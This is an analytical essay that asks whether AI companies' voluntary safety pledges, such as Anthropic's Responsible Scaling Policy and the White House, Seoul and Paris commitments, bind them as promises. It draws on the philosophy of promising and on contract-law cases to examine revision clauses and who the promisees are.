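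A good test of joint commitment is how signatories treat each other's failures. If they had committed themselves as a body, the twelve companies that published frameworks had standing to demand an explanation from the eight that didn't. If it never occurred to them to ask, they probably saw themselves as making separate pledges. The White House commitments look even less like a joint commitment, since companies signed in three rounds over a year and dealt with the government. The Frontier Model Forum is a more likely example, because its members meet and work on shared standards. Wang and colleagues note that it publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with their pledges. Its members' higher scores may reflect this, but they are also among the largest developers and already had more to publish.

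Besides the two situations in which Anthropic will delay a model, the RSP commits it to making a significant effort to match any rival's safety measure that is much better than its own and costs no more to adopt. According to GovAI, Anthropic started with strict requirements under the old policy and could relax them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

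These commitments are about competitors, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily owe them to competitors. No rival asked for or accepted them. They are closer to the opening move in Hume's story, when one farmer announces that he will help if his neighbour does. Anthropic hopes the commitments will help prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety. If other developers responded with burdensome precautions, Anthropic would benefit from their restraint, and it would then be unfair for Anthropic not to match it. But the convention would be hard to start because each side has to see what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

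Until such a convention exists, a developer that carries on isn't free-riding on its rivals. This supports part of Anthropic's case for the 2026 revision. If no other company was going to pause, Anthropic took no unfair advantage of them by declining to pause as well. But this addresses only a complaint from rivals. Suppose a man promises his neighbour that he will stop watering his lawn during a drought, and then finds that the whole street is still watering. If he turns his sprinkler back on, he exploits nobody's restraint, but he still breaks his promise to his neighbour.

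### Whether one withdrawal damages the practice

Ordinary promising will survive anything an AI company does, just as conversation survives many lies. The practice of publishing safety frameworks is much smaller and probably more fragile. About a dozen companies take part, and many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A single withdrawal could weaken the practice, especially if the company that started it is the one to withdraw.

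GovAI worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer lowers its standards, others have a market incentive to follow. thezvi thinks the revision made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate. If so, the revision also harmed developers that sincerely want to bind themselves, because fewer people will now believe them.

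So far there is little sign that other companies have rushed to follow. Zhu found that 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments before 2026 were weakenings, compared with 72 per cent in 2026. Excluding Anthropic's own version 3.0, the 2026 figure falls to about 60 per cent for the other five companies that revised their frameworks that year. This evidence is rough, because some of those revisions may have come out before Anthropic's, and a simple count gives a minor edit the same weight as the loss of a pause commitment. But it suggests that companies were loosening their frameworks well before February 2026 and didn't need Anthropic's example.

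The damage also has to be compared with the alternative. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and then relied on the old policy's exception when competitors proved careless. GovAI thought this would tempt the company to play down how much risk it was adding. Companies probably harm the practice less by openly withdrawing pledges than by keeping impressive ones on their websites and arguing their way around them.

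Some people believe the practice had already failed. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary commitments to slow down made sense in 2024, when they might have been first steps towards an international agreement, but no longer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed, and said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. They may be right, but believing that the practice has failed can help it to fail. Anthropic had been the first to offer, and in Hume's story each farmer helps because he expects the other to.

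## What a pledge binds a company to when it may revise it

Companies write revision clauses to try to settle in advance which changes they may make to a safety pledge. On the authority account, a promisor gives up the power to change its mind, so a revision clause threatens the whole pledge.

### Promising as handing over authority

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the idea in 1955, writing that a promisee gains "a temporary authority or sovereignty in relation to some specific matter" over the promisor's will (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Once Ana has promised Ben a lift to the airport, Ben decides whether she has to drive. Joseph Raz justified this power by what it lets people do together. David Owens, another British philosopher, thinks people often want the authority for its own sake. Someone who is promised a lift home gains the right to require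 it, and may value having that right, not just knowing whether the lift will come.

Owens's point fits the public's position well, because someone who thinks Anthropic would probably pause anyway may still not want the decision to be Anthropic's alone. His account also works better than the expectation account for companies that nobody believes.

To bind itself by a pledge, a company must give someone else authority over what it does. Suppose Ana promises Ben that she will do something on Friday morning. If only Ben can release her, he has authority over her morning, but if she can release herself, she seems to have kept that authority. A company whose board can vote to amend its pledge seems to be in much the same position.

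### Hobbes's objection and the replies

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign could not be subject to his own laws, because he could repeal any law that troubled him, and "he is free, that can be free when he will". For the same reason, Hobbes thought nobody could be bound to himself. Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in 1959. If I owe a duty to someone, that person has a right and can waive it. So if I owed a duty to myself, I could release myself from it whenever I liked, which Singer thought absurd. A company that writes its own safety policy and may revise it is in much the same position as Hobbes's sovereign.

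Daniel Muñoz replies in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) that duties to oneself are real even though people can release themselves from them. Having the power to end a duty is different from having ended it. A parliament can repeal a speed limit, but until it does, a member who drives too fast breaks the law. Similarly, when Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late under version 1.0 of the RSP, it broke its own rule, even though it could have lengthened the interval between evaluations beforehand and later did.

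A public pledge also differs from a promise to oneself because it is made to other people. Tim Oakley argued in 2017 that people can sometimes release themselves even from duties they owe to others. For example, a hotel guest who may cancel until six in the evening can free herself without asking the hotel, but if she neither cancels nor turns up, she owes it for the room. She was obliged to turn up or cancel in time, and the hotel can hold her to that, even though, as Hobbes could point out, she was never obliged to turn up.

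A revision clause need not destroy a promise, but it changes what the company has promised. If the company can cancel the pledge simply by acting differently, no promise is left. If it has to publish the change first, people can insist that it do so. If it can cancel only for certain reasons, people keep the authority to hold it to the pledge in all other cases.

Who has to agree to a revision also matters. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes. Since April 2026 the trustees have had to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but they do not have to approve changes to the policy. If the trustees had a veto, the people running the company could no longer release it from its pledge by themselves, though the public would still have no authority, because the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

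### The revision clauses compared

Most companies keep a general right to update their frameworks, and several also describe circumstances in which they might relax them. The wording varies a good deal:

| Text | When the company may loosen its pledge | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments |
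| RSP 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | If a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, say so publicly, add no meaningful risk and stay safer than the rival |
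| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | As understanding improves, or if others in the field don't adopt similar protocols | Review the framework periodically |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | As the science develops | Publish the change and the reasons for it |
| Roadmap under RSP 3.4 (2026) | At any time | Report the change and "strive" not to weaken a goal just because it proves unachievable |

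Anthropic's first clause was the narrowest. The company expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting its tests, and mentioned "a substantial loosening" only as a response to the emergency. The clause in version 2 was considerably broader because an ordinary competitor could trigger it. Anthropic wrote that if that happened, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small.

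When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it summarised its own clause as "we may adjust our requirements", but the clause's conditions are stricter than that suggests. OpenAI undertook to remain more protective than a careless rival, whereas Anthropic's second clause set no such minimum. Without a minimum, each company could cite the other's lower standard as a reason to lower its own.

The Seoul text allows more revision than it first appears to. The signatories wrote that their approaches to the agreed outcomes "may evolve in the future". The outcomes are general, such as managing risks effectively, while the undertaking not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high is listed as an approach. A signatory could therefore argue that even this undertaking may evolve, provided the signatory explains the change.

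The roadmap is the easiest to change. Anthropic calls it "subject to change" and keeps an archive of goals that it has completed or meaningfully modified. Yet it is the only text in the table with a rule against revising for a particular bad reason, namely that the company is about to miss a goal. In version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it hopes this expectation will push staff to do difficult work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The company promises only to "strive" to follow the rule, which is a weak commitment, but it evidently sees that goals have little effect if people can lower them to avoid failing.

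### Four readings of a revisable pledge

The harder problem is how a special clause about rivals fits with a general right to amend. Someone who reads "we commit to pause" in a policy that the company may revise could understand the combination in at least four ways:

- **No promise.** The company has described its present plans. It may not lie about them, but it is free to depart from them.
- **A promise to follow the current text.** The company must obey the policy until it changes it. It may not pass a danger threshold without the required safeguards and amend the policy afterwards.
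- **A promise about procedure.** The company must also make changes in the way it said it would, and give notice. It may not edit the policy quietly.
- **A promise about reasons.** The company must also have the right kind of reason for changing its central pledge. It may not drop the pledge just because keeping it has become expensive.

Anthropic's treatment of the RSP counts against the reading that it made no promise and so had nothing to break in February 2026. The text it published that month lets staff report possible noncompliance anonymously and provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. A strict internal rule could explain the reporting channel, but it is harder to see why a company that owed outsiders nothing would pay them to check its compliance and tell the public about a three-day delay. The no-promise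 reading fits the roadmap much better, because Anthropic tells readers that its goals there are not hard commitments.

Anthropic seems to have kept any promise to follow the current text. It dropped the pause commitment before the commitment had required a pause.

Such a promise protects people very little. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated ASL-3 for a new model. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) than through theft. That may well be right, but if Anthropic owed people only obedience to the current text, it would not have needed any reason for the change. A company could keep a perfect record by amending every rule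 in the week before it applied. People would have an accurate description of the company's rules but could count on very little beyond that.

A promise about procedure offers more. Anthropic mostly kept its promise, but Zhu's comparison showed that its record of the changes was incomplete. Anthropic's changelog lists the main changes in version 2.0, while the entry for version 3.0 calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary.

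The July 2026 revision was better in this respect. Version 3.0 committed Anthropic to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, while Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic states this plainly in the changelog and says it made the change because some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Employees who lost access may disagree, but they can see what changed and argue about it.

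The revision procedure is weaker on notice. Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and the policy requires no more than that. Same-day publication keeps a policy from being secret, but it gives nobody time to object or make other plans. If the procedure is supposed to protect people who relied on the pledge, it should include a delay between publishing a revision and putting it into effect.

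### Did Anthropic limit its reasons?

The argument over Anthropic's February 2026 revision is mostly about whether the company had promised anything about its reasons for revising. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic was free to revise its key commitments, because the RSP had always included a warning that the company might do so if rivals didn't make similar ones. On this view, critics of the revision are objecting to Anthropic's use of a right it had openly reserved.

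The grounds Anthropic had reserved for loosening its commitments were narrower than the ones it used. In 2023 it mentioned an extreme emergency. From 2024, the condition was that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic cites the prospect of a race with careless rivals, which it writes "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This forecast does not amount to an extreme emergency, and it probably does not meet the 2024 condition either. The 2024 clause also let Anthropic lower particular safeguards, but did not mention abolishing the commitment they served.

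Anthropic can fairly answer that the clause about rivals described one thing it might do under the policy, while the board's power to amend the policy was separate and had no list of permitted reasons. But this doesn't explain why the company described such specific circumstances. If a landlord writes that he may enter a flat in an emergency, his tenant will assume that he may not enter whenever he likes. Anthropic could say that it was only warning readers about the most likely case, but the wording of version 1.0 counts against this. Readers told to expect incremental updates, with substantial loosening only in an emergency, would naturally conclude that other substantial loosening was ruled out.

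Karnofsky's reasons for the change differ in emphasis from the official ones. He says it was primarily about learning from design flaws. This looks like a permitted reason, because Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy as it learned more. That statement would plainly have covered a revision made after discovering that a test didn't measure what it was supposed to, or that another safeguard worked better.

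But Karnofsky also learned that Anthropic could not meet its highest security standards in time without pausing, which is the situation the pause commitment was written for. A company can't sensibly promise to pause if its safeguards fall behind while reserving the right to withdraw the promise because they are about to. If that is a permitted reason, the promise will fail whenever someone needs it. It would be different if Anthropic had learned that the safeguards were unnecessary, but Karnofsky argues mainly that pausing unilaterally would do little good, or even harm. If he is right, that could excuse Anthropic for not keeping its promise, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic never made one.

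Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept a promise about its reasons, because a changelog doesn't reveal motives and a company that wants to abandon a burdensome pledge can usually find a respectable reason. Such a promise might also lead people to defend bad rules, which Karnofsky thinks had begun to happen. He wanted critics to judge changes on their merits without presuming that any change was suspect. That request is reasonable for changes to test intervals, but less reasonable for changes to a commitment that was meant to hold even after the company's view of the merits had changed.

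On the most plausible interpretation, therefore, Anthropic could revise the details of the RSP for almost any sincere reason if it did so openly, but it could drop the central pledge only for reasons like those it had given. On that interpretation, the February revision broke a promise, even though no pause was due yet. The evidence for this interpretation is better for people who read version 1.0 than for those who first read version 2.2, which had the broader clause.

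### Changing a pledge by changing a definition

The same questions arise about the pledges that remain. Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations, and both depend on whether the model is "highly capable". Anthropic can therefore change its commitment by changing what counts as "highly capable", without rewording the pledge to delay.

In version 3.0, Anthropic defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It revised this definition in April and again in July. The current version requires the pace of progress to double compared with both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. In the July changelog, Anthropic also says it decided not to count a case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other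 factors keep the overall rate flat or slowing.

A critic could call that a loosening, since models might do an enormous share of the research without triggering the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate doesn't show. Its explanation gets some support from the fact that four months later it declared it had met the threshold. A company redefining the threshold to avoid it would be unlikely to do that.

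Even so, the declaration may not have triggered the commitments, because it rested on expectations about future models. Zinner notes that the day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The commitments apply when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or will "imminently" do so. Anthropic decides when that is, so if people have a right to the delay, the promisor interprets the terms of that right.

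### What contract law does with reserved discretion

Courts have long had to work out what people can fairly expect from someone who says "I will, unless I decide otherwise". Their answers are a useful check on the four readings, though they don't settle what Anthropic owed morally.

Contract law traditionally treats a promise that the promisor can drop at will as illusory, so it binds the promisor to nothing. This is the legal counterpart of Hobbes's objection. Courts avoid this result when they can, often by holding that a party must use its discretion in good faith. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could find tenants on terms that satisfied him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never bound himself. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases honestly and could not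 just claim to be dissatisfied.

*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) involved something closer to a revision clause. The bank had reserved the right to change the terms of its customers' accounts, and used it to require them to take disputes to arbitration. A California appeal court held that the clause did not let the bank add an entirely new kind of term that customers could not have had in mind when they signed up. The court also objected to using this power to recapture an opportunity that the bank had given up in the original agreement.

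That describes the complaint against Anthropic well. In 2023 the company gave up the option of carrying on with inadequate safeguards, and in 2026 it took that option back. But the comparison is limited, because the bank added a subject that the original agreement did not cover, while Anthropic changed a term that had been in its policy from the beginning. Customers who accept a company's right to change terms should expect that right to apply to terms already in the agreement.

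*Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, a 2000 California Supreme Court decision, favours Anthropic more. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In January 1990 it warned them that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April so that it could compete more flexibly. Sixty former managers sued.

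A federal appeals court asked the California court whether an employer could end such a policy before the condition it had specified occurred. The court ruled, four to three, that an employer could end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. The majority said this did not make the promise illusory, because Pacific Bell had to follow the policy while it was in force. The dissenters thought that an employer that promises to keep a policy until a condition occurs should have to keep it until then.

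The parallel with Anthropic is close, since both companies named circumstances in which they might retreat and then retreated when those circumstances had not occurred. The majority in *Asmus* enforced something like a promise about how the company could end its policy, while the dissenters would have enforced something like a promise about why it could. So the case shows that, at least in law, a stated ground for ending a policy need not be the only one.

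Pacific Bell also gave its managers more than Anthropic gave the public. The managers had more than five months between the announcement and the end of the policy, on top of a warning nearly two years earlier, while the public had no formal notice of version 3.0. The managers also had about six years of job security before the policy ended. Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29 months, when few people expected the most dangerous models to arrive, so the public benefited less from it.

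There is also a reason not to apply the majority's rule to morality unchanged. One of the court's worries was that employers would otherwise be stuck with old personnel policies forever, because the condition in Pacific Bell's policy was too vague to show when the policy would end. A pledge about catastrophic risk, however, is supposed to be hard to escape. If a company could end one by giving a few months' notice, it could time the notice to expire just before the danger arrived.

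### California's rule on changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, gives part of this legal force. Since January 2026, a large developer of frontier models has had to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material modification, publish the modified framework and a justification. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

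The statute therefore makes the promise to follow the current text a legal duty and adds a duty to explain changes. A developer may publish a change after making it. The statute sets no standard for the explanation, so a company could presumably comply by writing that the old rule had become too expensive.

Even this doesn't apply directly to the RSP, because Anthropic addresses such laws in separate documents. A company can keep its boldest pledges in a voluntary policy and put more cautious ones in the document the state can enforce.

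Anthropic's newest pledges are still voluntary. In November 2026 it said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It called the waiting period experimental, and Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise such steps over time. If Anthropic moved the waiting period into the SB 53 framework, the company would have to observe the period until it published a change. Anthropic could give outsiders more authority by promising not to shorten the period without several months' notice, or without the consent of someone it doesn't control.

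## Pledges to governments and to the public

A company can't give outsiders authority over a pledge unless particular outsiders receive that authority. To find the promisee, we can ask whom the company addressed, who accepted the pledge, who could release the company from it, and who could complain on their own behalf if the company broke it. All four answers were Ben when Ana promised him a lift to the airport, but with safety pledges the answers often differ from one another.

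### Promisees and beneficiaries

Suppose Ben has to spend a week in hospital, and Ana promises him that she will look after his six-year-old daughter, Ella. Ella gains most from the promise, but Ben is the promisee because Ana made it to him and he accepted. If his mother offers to come instead, he can release Ana without asking Ella. Ella is a *beneficiary*, someone who gains if Ana keeps the promise but has no power to cancel it.

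If Ana doesn't turn up, Ben can complain that she broke her promise to him. Ella also has a complaint, because Ana left a small child without an adult. She has this complaint even if she never heard about the promise, and Ben can't waive it. He can release Ana from the week of childcare, but he can't permit her to leave Ella beside a busy road.

Acceptance matters because nobody can force a promise on someone else. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, compares a promise to a gift. If the other person refuses it, the speaker has only tried to promise. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* gives a related example, in which someone announces that she has resolved to run a marathon but does not thereby promise her listeners that she will. A safety policy that a company simply publishes may be only an announcement of this kind.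 Pledges that a government asked for are easier to treat as promises, because the government was there to accept them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The US government clearly accepted the commitments of July 2023, since the Biden administration had sought and published them. In its introduction to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House document that lists all eight, the administration wrote that companies "have a duty to do right by the public". The most natural reading is that the government was the promisee and the public the beneficiary, roughly like Ben and Ella.

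The companies also said that they "intend" to keep the commitments until there are regulations on largely the same subjects. This resembles a promise to look after Ella until her grandmother arrives, although "intend" is weaker than "promise". The companies didn't specify whose regulations would count, or what would happen if these covered only some of the issues. California, New York and the European Union now regulate some of the same subjects by requiring safety frameworks. But the clause was presumably meant to avoid a gap between the pledges and the law, so each commitment should last until a rule replaces it. For example, a Californian law on catastrophic risk would not end a pledge to reward outsiders who find security flaws.

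The companies that joined in September 2023 accepted the same clause. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, where their pledges mention particular models, they apply to any generative model more powerful than the company's own best, whereas the July pledges applied only to models more powerful than any in the industry.

Oddly, the clause means that the pledges stay in force if a government declines to regulate, unless it releases the companies from them. CGTN (2026) reports that Donald Trump scrapped Biden's AI oversight order on his first day back in office. That order, which was separate from the pledges, required companies to share safety test results with the government. Repealing it removed a legal requirement but did not by itself release anyone from a promise. Similarly, if Ana has promised to visit Ben, he doesn't release her from that promise when he stops asking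 visitors to take their shoes off.

The new administration probably inherited the power to release the companies. The companies made their commitments to the US government, which continues when its leaders change, just as a company does. Nobody thinks that Biden, now a private citizen, could release Google. But to release the companies, the administration would have to tell them that it no longer holds them to their commitments. Losing interest is not enough, just as a creditor does not cancel a debt by forgetting to ask for her money.

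Officials accepted the commitments for the public's sake, which also morally limits how they may use this power. If a guardian forgives a debt that a friend owes to a child, the guardian wrongs the child, and a friend who knew what was going on can hardly claim that the debt is gone. A company that lobbied for its own release would be in a similar position unless the release also served the public. In practice, the larger risk is that nobody complains about unmet commitments. The average signatory could show that it had met only about half of the indicators Wang and colleagues checked, but the party best placed to object is now an administration that never asked for the commitments.

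### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but the companies did not address them to anyone in particular. The companies undertook to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, and to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where each company has its headquarters.

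It is not clear that governments in general accepted these commitments. In the joint statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, the signatory governments commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation but only "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. In diplomatic language, noting something implies neither approval nor disapproval. The two hosts went further by presenting the commitments to the world as an achievement of their summit, so they are the best candidates for the promisee if any government is.

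But the hosts probably could not release the companies. If British and South Korean ministers told Zhipu.ai, a Chinese signatory, that it no longer had to keep its risks below its own thresholds, people elsewhere would not think it had been released. So either the Seoul commitments have no promisee in the ordinary sense, or the companies made them to a much larger group than the governments that announced them.

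### The Accord and the Paris Call

Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 are more explicit about their audience. Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "morally binding" when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control: monitoring its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies write that these layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

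That stated purpose is close to the third condition of Principle F, that the person acts in order to give assurance. A customer who reads and believes the Accord therefore has a better claim under the expectation account than most readers of a safety framework.

The president's role is harder to interpret. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I signed it as president." His signature could make him the promisee, or only a witness, who couldn't release the companies from their promise. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the compact from the companies, which suggests that he was the promisee, because people usually extract promises made to themselves. If so, he or a later president could release the companies, but customers who had come to rely on the controls could still claim that they were owed fair warning.

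Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord has no clause that ends it when regulation takes effect. The signatories write that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and that they are committed to these steps whether or not anyone requires them.

Governments are among those making the promise in the Paris Call of 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that "policy makers, researchers and developers are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This is closer to Gilbert's joint commitment than any of the earlier pledges, because the parties undertake one task together. France and OpenAI could each complain if the other stopped taking part, and neither could leave without the agreement of the other parties. The Dutch government's website classes the text as a diplomatic statement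 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), which suits an agreement whose parties are mainly addressing each other.

The public is again a beneficiary. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed and promised mechanisms for shutting models down. The French AI safety group CeSIA fairly complained that the Call lacks enforcement, but a promise can bind without it. Each signatory has the standing to demand that the others keep their word, though it may not want to.

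### Early access for the British government

Nobody disputes that the companies signed something in these cases. People do disagree about whether the companies ever promised the early access to new models that the British government claims.

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to giving "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. In November, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, he announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Google had shared its Gemini model, but only with its safety training and filters in place, which limited what the testers could learn. Jack Clark,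 a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing models before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

Some critics concluded that the companies had broken a promise. Others doubted that the companies had made one, because most of the evidence for it came from the government.

Uptake usually fails because the promisee never hears the promise or doesn't accept it. Here the government accepted eagerly, but it may have accepted more than the companies had offered. "Early or priority access" could mean a copy of the model months before release, or generous access soon after it. If the companies meant the second and Sunak understood the first, he accepted a promise they hadn't made.

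A prime minister can't make a promise on a company's behalf. But he made his announcement in public, and the companies could have corrected it. If they thought he had overstated their offer, and could see that officials were planning their testing around his announcement, Scanlon's Principle L would have required them to warn the officials. A private message would have been enough. If they gave no warning, the companies are open to criticism even if they never promised anything.

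Later agreements have been more explicit. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models before release. With terms like these, both sides can tell whether a company has kept its word.

When a company makes a pledge under a secret framework, officials can accept it and hold the company to it, but nobody else can accept it, rely on it or notice if the company breaks it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June, under which the government would review frontier models in confidence.

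### Did pledges hold back regulation?

Officials who hold back a law because companies have pledged to do what it would require are relying on those pledges, much as Nadia relied on her employer's pledge when she turned down a higher salary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the RSP on these grounds, arguing that Anthropic and its staff had used its commitments to make the case for voluntary if-then rules at a time when governments were more open to stricter regulation.

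Drake Thomas replied that the aim had been to help regulation, because lawmakers would find it easier to write if-then commitments into law if companies showed that they worked and made them something like an industry standard. He accepted that this had failed. Political will had changed, other companies had adopted little of the substance, and it had proved extremely hard to specify precise thresholds years in advance. He regarded learning how hard this was as a kind of success, because a company can drop a bad rule from a voluntary policy, whereas the same rule in a law might have caused a backlash. He also asked Ó hÉigeartaigh to explain how Anthropic's statements about the strength of its commitments had made regulation less likely.

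Thomas's reply is a good defence against a charge of bad intentions. But people can lead others to rely on them without intending to, and Principle L covers expectations that people create through carelessness. To show that officials relied on the pledges, a critic would need evidence that they would have acted differently without them.

The evidence is mixed. The Biden administration called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" and wrote that new laws would be necessary, so it did not openly treat them as a substitute for laws. California's law partly fulfills Thomas's hopes, but it doesn't require companies to pause.

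Britain may be a better example of a government that relied on the companies' pledges. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that the country would not rush to regulate, and his government concentrated on testing models, which depended on companies' cooperation. But he also argued that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, which would have been a reason to wait even without the pledges.

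Basu describes the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. But the administration had opposed stricter rules well before September. According to CGTN, Trump's adviser David Sacks had called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". The administration therefore probably didn't forgo regulation in reliance on the companies' pledges, since it hadn't intended to regulate anyway.

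If officials did hold back from passing a protective law because of a company's pledge, most of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose Ben cancels a childminder because Ana has promised to come. If Ana stays away, the child, Ella, is left alone, and Ana could have foreseen this. People who go without the law's protection are in much the same position as Ella. They would have a complaint even if they had never heard of the pledge, and even if the officials forgave the company.

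### What companies owe to people who never heard the pledge

Such a complaint depends on showing that a pledge changed what officials did. In many cases nobody can show this, and most people have never heard of the RSP or the Seoul commitments, so the expectation account gives them no claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three other proposals about promises and oaths that lack an ordinary promisee, and a dispute about Google helps compare them.

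In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety testing, and the first document about the testing appeared about three weeks later. The signatories asked the company to publish such reports on a fixed timetable and to disclose which outside bodies had tested each model. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that testers had included Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute had received the model only after its release.

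Google had a reasonable defence based on the text. The Seoul signatories undertook to be transparent and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their testing, but they set no deadline. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google and other companies made a more specific promise, a report for every significant new public release within scope, but they made it to the American government.

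Even if Google did break its word, it is not obvious that these parliamentarians had standing to complain. They were not writing on behalf of the British government, which had announced the pledge. Some of them, including the campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne, sit in the House of Lords, so voters had not elected them to speak for the public. Google's home government, as the Seoul text defines it, is the United States government.

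**Promisees who are not yet specified.** Hallie Liberto (2018) argues that a promise can bind before anyone has accepted it, and even before the promisee is specified. She says that acceptance, or uptake, has a "backward reach" because it can come after the obligation has begun. For example, a dog owner who puts up a reward poster is bound to pay whoever finds the lost dog, though nobody yet knows who that will be.

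On this view, the parliamentarians could have become promisees by deciding to hold Google to its pledge, and their letter might count as acceptance. Anyone else who learned of the pledge could do the same. The view is less clear about people who first heard of Anthropic's pause commitment when newspapers reported its removal. If the obligation began in 2023, they could perhaps still accept the pledge and complain. If they had to accept while the pledge was still in force, they were too late, like someone who found the dog after the owner had taken the poster down. Releasing a company from its pledge would also be nearly impossible, because nobody could speak for everyone who might still accept it.

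Albrecht (2018) thinks that a promisor can sometimes accept a promise on the promisee's behalf. Parents who promise a young child a good education can accept the promise for the child, just as they might accept a gift of money. But they can do this only because they are already responsible for the child. AI companies are not the public's guardians, and treating them as if they were would be dangerous, because a company that could accept its own pledge on the public's behalf could presumably also release itself from it.

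A government is a more suitable proxy, although this goes beyond Albrecht's cases, where the promisor is also the proxy. The complaint would then belong to the public, and the government would make it for them. The parliamentarians accepted nothing on the public's behalf in Seoul, but they could fairly have pressed ministers to complain. This view gives little support to critics of Anthropic's withdrawal, because no government appears to have accepted the pause commitment for anyone.

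Kyle Fruh (2019) argues that an oath creates an obligation owed to nobody. If he is right, a doctor who takes the Hippocratic oath is bound by it, but nobody can release her. This account fits a pledge to the world at large, and it would explain why British ministers can't release Zhipu.ai from its pledge. Anyone may criticise a company that breaks such a pledge, but the parliamentarians would have no more standing than a critic in Brazil, and Google would owe none of them an apology.

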